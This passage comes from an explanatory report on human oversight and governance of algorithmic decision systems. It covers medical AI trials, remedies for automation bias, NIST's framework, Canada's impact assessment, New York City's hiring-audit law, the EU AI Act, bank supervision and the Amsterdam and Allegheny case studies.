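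A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

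| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. The confidence intervals are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The two teams used different tools and measured different things, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable concern, and hospitals should measure it, but researchers have not established that it occurs.

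### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for a successful combination comes from the MASAI trial, which included 105,934 Swedish women aged 40 to 74. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. The trial compared this with having software first score each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University notes.

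The figures below come from Sánchez's review. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
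| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading. The trial's last report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), met its aim of showing that screening with AI was no worse than the old arrangement on interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance, and AusDoc's headline goes further than the data.

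The trial covered one round of screening in one country, and less experienced radiologists might get different results, as AJMC points out. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. It also introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Still, people had a different role in MASAI than in the welfare office. A radiologist examined every mammogram for cancer, rather than checking the software for mistakes. The software determined which women would benefit most from a second reading.

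### Do the usual remedies work?

Designers have proposed many ways to make overseers more reliable, and have tested some of them much more than others.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the AI's output | The overseer notices faulty reasoning | Many experiments, with mixed results |
| Display the AI's confidence | The overseer concentrates on doubtful cases | Many experiments; no significant effect on average |
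| Have the person decide first | The AI's answer does not shape the person's own | A few experiments, some of them encouraging |
| Train overseers | They learn when the AI fails | Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it |
| Plant known errors | Overseers stay alert and managers can measure them | None in the studies discussed here |
| Rotate staff | Overseers stay fresh and keep their skills | No direct test in the studies discussed here |

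Explanations have helped less than many people expected. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the biased AI influenced professionals even though they could see how it had graded each characteristic of an applicant.

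In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice, though this finding is exploratory too. The results may conflict because explanations make people more likely to follow advice, which would help those who might otherwise ignore good advice but mislead them when the advice is bad.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a better-supported way to reduce over-reliance, and Green considers it promising. It takes time, because the person has to do the whole task. The welfare official could not properly assess a claim and then compare her answer with the software's in 2.4 minutes. An office could reserve the method for a sample of cases or the most serious ones.

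Training helps less than managers might hope. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Sánchez describes a more recent trial in which doctors who had studied AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. The trial shows that training is not enough, but training may still reduce such errors.

Even without trial evidence, planted errors are attractive because they let the welfare office estimate what share of errors the official catches. The office can't learn this from her ordinary work, since it doesn't know which real errors she missed. If it added six fake errors a day to her queue, she would see 120 in a month of 20 working days. If she caught 90, her manager would know that she catches 75% of errors of that kind, give or take about eight points. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and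 each takes time away from a real claimant.

Rotation could mean shorter shifts, which makes sense if vigilance falls with fatigue. It could also mean regular periods of work without AI to preserve skills. The Polish clinics happened to do something like this by switching the tool off on some days, but detection on those days still fell. Without a comparison group that used AI every day, it is unclear whether the breaks helped.

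### What separates the successes from the failures

The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment were free to ignore the AI and had several minutes for a short task. But they saw only the facts that the AI had already used, and the people they chose without AI did no better than people picked at random, so they had little basis for knowing when the advice was wrong. By contrast, the people classifying birds were better at the task than the AI, and the radiologists in MASAI could examine the image themselves.

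It also matters whether a person can check the output on the spot. When software marks a possible polyp, the doctor can look at the same piece of bowel and decide. A loan officer has no immediate way to check a prediction that a borrower will default. She may not find out for years whether it was right, and if she refuses the loan, she never will. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend giving overseers feedback on how their decisions turned out, and monitoring both the AI's advice and the final decisions for bias.

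These comparisons span studies of very different tasks, so they suggest causes but don't prove them. They do imply that having a person approve each decision will become less useful as AI improves, because the person will less often be the better judge. People can still help by supplying facts the system doesn't have, or by hearing claimants whose circumstances don't fit the form. Some claimants will also want a person to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

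Before relying on an overseer, an organisation can compare how the person alone, the system alone and the two together perform on old cases with known outcomes. If the welfare office did this, it would learn that its official was adding seven errors a day. It could then send her objections to a second reviewer, or move her from approving every case to investigating the claims the software handles worst.

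## Who makes organisations follow these practices?

A welfare office could learn from its old cases that the official who checks its software's output adds more errors than she removes, but it has little reason to look, because the test costs money and a bad result would embarrass whoever bought the software. Governments and standards bodies have tried several ways to give organisations a reason to check.

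| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's voluntary framework | The organisation itself | Goals and risk limits it sets for itself | None |
| Internal governance | Managers and internal auditors | Company policy | Whatever managers decide |
| Canada's impact assessment | The department, plus expert reviewers for riskier systems | A federal directive | Management measures within government |
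| New York City's hiring law | An auditor the employer hires, and a city agency | A duty to audit and publish, with no pass mark | Up to $1,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the developer; national authorities can inspect | Legal duties on data, testing, oversight and other matters | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US bank supervision | Government examiners | Banking law and the bank's own risk controls | Orders and fines |

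### NIST's four functions

The best-known voluntary scheme is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency was still preparing when Schwartz and colleagues wrote about bias. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework divides risk management into four functions, which the table illustrates with the example of an employer that wants software to rank job applicants.

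| Function | What the organisation does | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, assigns responsibility, trains staff and keeps a list of its AI systems | A named executive answers for the software, and recruiters learn its limits |
| Map | Works out the purpose, the users, the people affected and the likely harms, then decides whether to go ahead | The employer finds that the software learned from its past hiring, and considers doing without it |
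| Measure | Tests the system before and during use, and records the risks it can't measure | Analysts compare selection rates by group every quarter |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and prepares for failure | The personnel director suspends the ranking if the gap exceeds the employer's limit |

The Govern function applies throughout. Most organisations would set it up first and then start on Map, but they can carry out the functions in any order and should keep returning to them.

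The 2023 framework lists seven trustworthiness characteristics, including accountability, which had no separate entry in the 2022 list. Human oversight still appears only among the tasks. NIST describes all seven characteristics as attributes of a socio-technical system and warns that dealing with them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

Some of the tasks would have helped in cases described earlier. These tasks include considering alternatives that don't use AI, giving affected people a way to report problems and appeal, and making someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A city that had done all this might not have treated a housing score as the final decision.

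But the framework sets no limit on risk. One employer could tolerate a gap of five percentage points between groups and another a gap of 30, and both could truthfully say they follow it. Each may also choose whichever of the framework's tasks suit it. In 2023 NIST left the question of whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy to future evaluations.

A voluntary framework can gain some legal force when a law refers to it. Texas's AI law of 2025, for example, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. NIST published that guidance in July 2024 as a "profile", which adapts its voluntary framework to one technology or sector. In April 2026 NIST proposed another profile for critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

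The public can at least read NIST's framework and compare a company's conduct with it. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Incentives inside the organisation

These arrangements all depend on people inside the organisation with the time and standing to do the work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. Their companies organised work around product launches, so concerns that threatened a launch date were unwelcome. Managers rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut these workers off from the colleagues they relied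 on. As a result, people who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

Checking also burdens some people and benefits others. If a proper test of the hiring software delayed its launch by a month, the product manager would miss a target, and the applicants who benefited would never know about the test. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies often acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or regulation.

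Other organisations may be willing but poorly equipped. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports on a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have made these checks. A law requiring every hospital to test its models would therefore be hardest on the poorest ones, unless it also funded staff to do the testing.

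Public bodies have similar trouble. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI. A year earlier, the state comptroller found that New York State had no effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

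### Canada's scored questionnaire

An impact assessment makes an organisation answer some of these questions before launch. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, obliges federal departments to complete one before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire with scored answers, and it works as follows:

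1. Officials answer questions about risk, such as how vulnerable the people affected are, how easily the department could reverse a decision, and what personal data the system uses. The tool converts their points into a percentage of the maximum.
2. They answer questions about mitigation, such as whom they consulted, how they tested the data and whether people can appeal. If they earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%.
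3. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, and the level determines what the department must do.
4. The department publishes the results.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | The software |
| II | 26% to 50% | Short-term and probably reversible | The software |
| III | 51% to 75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
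| IV | 76% to 100% | Permanent | A person |

If software for assessing disability claims has a risk score of 54%, it falls in Level III, and an official must make the final decision. If the department then earns 85% of the mitigation points, it passes the 80% threshold for a 15% reduction. The score falls to about 46% (0.85 × 54), which puts the system in Level II, where the software may decide alone. The department's extra precautions have removed the requirement for a human decision. This may be sensible, given how often human reviewers fail to catch errors, but claimants who want a person to decide would probably disagree. The threshold and the reduction are policy choices, and another government could reasonably have set them differently.

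The officials who answer the questions often want the system to go ahead, and one or two generous answers can move it down a level. Peer review, which the directive requires from Level II upwards, limits this. So does publication, because a disability group can read the answers and dispute them. Neither does much to catch harms that nobody thought to ask about. The directive also covers only the federal government, so Canadian banks and private employers don't have to follow it.

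### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to make private employers use outside auditors through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

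The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

In the invented example below, software decides which of 800 applicants get an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 236 | 47.2% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 114 | 38.0% | 0.81 |
| White applicants | 500 | 234 | 46.8% | 1.00 |
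| Black applicants | 300 | 116 | 38.7% | 0.83 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 86 | 43.0% | 0.86 |
| White women | 200 | 84 | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 0.60 |

As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The software meets this threshold for sex and for race separately, but the ratio for black women is far below it. The city requires auditors to report results for combinations of sex and race, which would have exposed the problem in the General Motors case. If a tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

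An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, and the German hiring system that gave people higher scores for wearing glasses might too. The audit also leaves out age and disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the software. However, publishing it would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

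After the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents it requires (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used a tool of this kind, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore reason that it needs no audit because its recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among several. Nobody outside the company can see how much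 weight the recruiters give the score.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing report does not show whether an employer obeyed the law. Green found a similar weakness in rules on "solely" automated decisions. In both cases, involving a person in the process removes the duty to check the machine, even if that person has little influence.

Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. An employer that sees a poor result before publication can stop using the tool, which is what the law's supporters would want. It can also decide that the law never covered the tool, and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

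Penalties could outweigh this temptation if employers expected to pay them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost more than $500,000. But an employer that expects nobody to notice may worry less about the fines than about publishing evidence against itself.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with auditors and others involved in the scheme, concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people disagreed about who qualified as an independent auditor. Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that a broad one would force small firms to pay for audits of trivial software, such as simple filters.

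### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit found enforcement in the first two years "ineffective", citing a poor complaints process and inaccurate reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

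*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a summary by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, gives figures for those reviews. The comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 companies as the city agency and found 17 potential violations, where the agency had found one. The 17 may not all be actual violations, since the state auditors had the same difficulty as the students in deciding which tools the law covered, but the two reviews still reached very different results.

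The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. This is a serious flaw because the system relies on complaints, and applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they know that software screened them. They normally learn that from the employer's notice, so an employer that posts neither the notice nor the audit is harder to catch than one that omits only the audit.

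The comptroller made 13 recommendations, which RiskTemplate describes as pushing the agency towards proactive enforcement, and the city promised improvements. Random inspections of employers could find undisclosed tools, but inspectors would still have to apply the narrow definition. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software and to explain any exemption it claims. A false declaration would be easier to prove than a wrong judgement about how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

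### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the developer, which knows more about the software than an employer using it does. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and public benefits, and AI in some products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The main duties correspond closely to the practices in this report.

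| Article | Duty | Related practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Impact assessment |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Work on datasets |
| 11 | Prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market | Documentation |
| 12 | Make the system keep automatic logs | Documentation and monitoring |
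| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover purpose, accuracy and limits | Documentation |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Human oversight |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | TEVV |
| 27 | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use | Impact assessment |

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system and mainly bind its developer. Article 27 binds certain deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a national authority. Participation has no row in the table because none of these articles requires it. The Act's preamble suggests that deployers involve representatives of affected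 groups where appropriate.

Fines for breaking the main duties in the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. But developers of most high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products, such as hiring and lending systems, certify their own compliance. National authorities can inspect them afterwards, so enforcement depends heavily on how many inspectors each country employs.

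Developers also have some discretion over whether the strict rules apply. A developer may conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. This resembles the New York exemption but adds two safeguards. The developer must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and it can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by predicting their performance would normally count as profiling, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

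Words such as "sufficiently representative" and "suitable" leave much to decide. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details, and a developer that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. The engineers and company representatives on the standards committees, whom few voters have heard of, will therefore often decide how to turn values into measures.

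The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and lending will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not sensibly prepare for duties whose technical details did not yet exist. A small firm might have paid for one set of tests in 2026 and then had to pay for another when the standards appeared. Several governments had also failed to appoint the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

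Opponents replied that people would go without the new protections for another 16 months in areas such as jobs, credit and benefits. They said the delay would reward companies that had waited, penalise those that had prepared on time, and encourage lobbyists to ask for another delay. The delay can also have lasting effects, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later significantly changes their design. A later start date therefore exempts more systems. The case for waiting is strongest for duties that depend on a technical standard, such as accuracy testing. It is weaker for Article 27, because a city does not need a standard to describe whom its benefits software might harm.

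### Bank examiners

American banks already have inspectors, and in autumn 2026 a federal banking regulator produced a framework to help them assess how banks use "super intelligence", or SI. Federal agencies now use this term for AI, following an executive order, and it does not imply that a system is smarter than people. The regulator's definition covers everything that the legal term "artificial intelligence" covered before, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI topic page with a new title.

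The bank framework is mainly for generative AI and for agents, which can act on their own. It has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control, data, testing, documentation, monitoring and independent challenge. Examiners should expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can send payments may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. None of the sixteen components is about consulting customers.

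The framework is mildly worded. Most of it consists of considerations that examiners may take into account, and banks don't have to set a separate limit for AI risk. It has force because the examiners who use it have legal power to look into a bank's affairs, so a bank cannot avoid examination by deciding that its loan software is exempt. Examiners can ask for test results, read the records and return to see whether managers have fixed a problem.

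The situation in New York is nearly the reverse, because the law imposes a definite duty but few officials look for violations. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, so refused borrowers can't read them and researchers can't count the failures as the students did in New York. Supervision is also expensive, and governments accept the cost for banks partly because a bank's collapse can damage the whole economy. Few governments would pay for similar inspections of every employer that buys hiring software.

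Examiners can also enforce only the law as it stands, and Regulation B no longer contains the effects test.

### Which values belong in a standard?

NIST's framework is now changing for political as well as technical reasons. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST (2026) announced on a page dated 9 December that a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, is open for public comment. The illustration on that page still shows the functions govern, map, measure and manage.

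The instruction affects some parts of the 2023 text more directly than others. One heading under Govern gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and a task under Map calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. A task under Measure covers the environmental impact of training models. The task of defining who oversees an AI system also falls under the diversity heading, so NIST would have to move that task if it deleted everything under that heading.

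The instruction does not mention fairness, bias or the framework's statement that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical in nature". NIST could therefore follow the instruction and still keep all seven trustworthiness characteristics, including "fair – with harmful bias managed".

Supporters of the change can argue on democratic grounds that voters elected a president who opposed diversity programmes, whereas the staff and workshop participants who shaped the 2023 framework are not accountable to voters. Supporters also object to each of the three subjects. They worry that official concern about misinformation can turn into pressure on companies to suppress lawful opinions. They also worry that diversity goals can lead an employer to treat people differently because of their race or sex, which they regard as discrimination. And they consider the carbon emissions from training a model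 irrelevant to whether it ranks job applicants well.

Critics answer that removing a value is as political as including it. Safety and privacy are values too, and no version of the framework could exclude all values. The critics also have practical reasons for keeping the deleted subjects. A team might have missed the failure that Joy Buolamwini found if the software had recognised its own members' faces. People who live near a data centre bear some of the burdens of an AI system, even if they never use it. A health chatbot that gives false information is defective, whatever the government calls the problem.

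The two sides disagree more about the reasons for some tests than about the tests themselves. An analyst can compare error rates by race without mentioning diversity, and a company may track its electricity use to save money. If the final text keeps such tests, removing words like "diversity" will matter less than either side suggests. The dispute is harder to resolve when the disputed value is the reason for the task, as with including people from affected groups on the team.

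Neither side has good evidence about the practical effect, because NIST published the 2023 framework without measuring whether any of its tasks made systems more trustworthy. Both versions are voluntary, so a company that built its procedures on the old text can keep all of them. The change matters more at companies where managers adopted a practice only because the framework listed it.

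## What happened where the practices were combined?

Two local governments adopted most of these practices together, and both let outsiders examine the results. Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation but dropped it after a live pilot. Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, introduced a model in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and still uses it.

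### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, which can delay the applicant's payments. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's initial check. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center republished their account as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

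The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's output. Amsterdam's team therefore chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each fact about an applicant affects the risk score. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

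Because the model was explainable, reporters could invent an applicant and see how it would score them. But an explainable model can still learn from poor examples. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and officials admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

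### The Participation Council's objection

In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. In March 2022, two months before the first test results, they asked the city to stop the experiment altogether. They wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones.

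The city could reply that caseworkers already look at every application, and that Smart Check also searched for honest mistakes that leave people in debt. That reply addresses the point about proportion better than the council's distrust. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors would become harder to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members had "too much emotion".

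The city went ahead with the pilot. The council could advise but not decide, an arrangement Arnstein called placation. Elected city councillors had little more influence, since they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

### Bias tests and reweighting

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so it compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first model.

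| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so someone who preferred that measure could have called the model biased against Dutch applicants.

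The city's measure also had a weakness. Based on the table, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition of fairness. But it would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate.

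To reduce the bias, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases had the label "investigation worthy". The team could count each of the 60 as 0.8 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.2. Each set then adds up to 48, so the model trains on a non-Western group in which half the cases, by weight, have the label. Counting each of the 40 labelled Western cases as 1.2 and each of the other 60 as 0.8 gives the Western group the same balance.

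In tests, reweighting removed nearly all of the gap by nationality, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The team did not try to correct other gaps. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

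### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, including under the old process, which the city had tested in the same way.

| Process | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
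| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main job. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing them. It probably sent too many because more than half the cases in its training files deserved investigation, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score that triggered an investigation. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. The weights that balanced the old files may have overcorrected for new applicants, but this is a guess.

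Chance may also have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women against 80 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance. De Koning wanted about another 12 months of testing and refinement, which might have shown whether chance explained the gap, but more applicants would have faced investigation in the meantime.

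Accounts of the pilot differ on whether a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the Pulitzer Center article, someone did. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the claim that the model did no better than caseworkers is based on a comparison with earlier results.

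Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards fail or succeed?

On one reading, Amsterdam shows that responsible development doesn't produce a fair system. The city chose an explainable model, removed sensitive facts, consulted experts and affected people, assessed the effects on human rights and corrected its data, and the model was still biased. De Zwart concludes that officials used every recommended tool on a project that was a bad idea from the start. He asks why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who haven't applied.

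On the other reading, the safeguards worked as intended. The city set out in advance what the model had to achieve, tested it on real applications, saw that it fell short and withdrew it before it affected more people. Some city staff also learned that the city's own caseworkers were biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

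The two readings are about different practices. Testing worked before and during the pilot, but reweighting did not produce a lasting result. Participation improved some details but did not affect the decision to go ahead. The value at stake was equal treatment, but the Participation Council was also defending people's right not to be suspected because of a statistical pattern, an objection that no bias test could have answered.

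Amsterdam successfully stopped the model, but this left the original problem in place. It returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

The public record is also incomplete. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still says, as the city believed before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff. A resident who read only this entry would not learn why the city stopped. Similarly, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the Participation Council with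 "valuable input" but omits its demand to end the project.

The city abolished the council in January 2024, within months of the council's call to stop Smart Check being proved partly right. The official notice, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. There is no evidence that the city was punishing the council for its criticism.

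### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate reports of child abuse, but lets staff decide whether to investigate less severe concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. In Allegheny County, call screeners make these decisions. A child may be hurt or killed if they dismiss a serious report, but investigating needlessly puts a family through an inquiry that could end in separation.

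Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped screeners by searching county records on the people in each report, including benefits, jail, juvenile probation and mental health records. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees one result for the household, based on its highest-scoring child. If this score reaches 18, the screener must order an investigation unless a supervisor agrees not to.

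Removal is an awkward proxy for harm to the child because the authorities decide whether it happens. A high score can lead to an investigation, which can lead to a removal, so the tool can help cause the outcome that evaluators later use to judge its accuracy.

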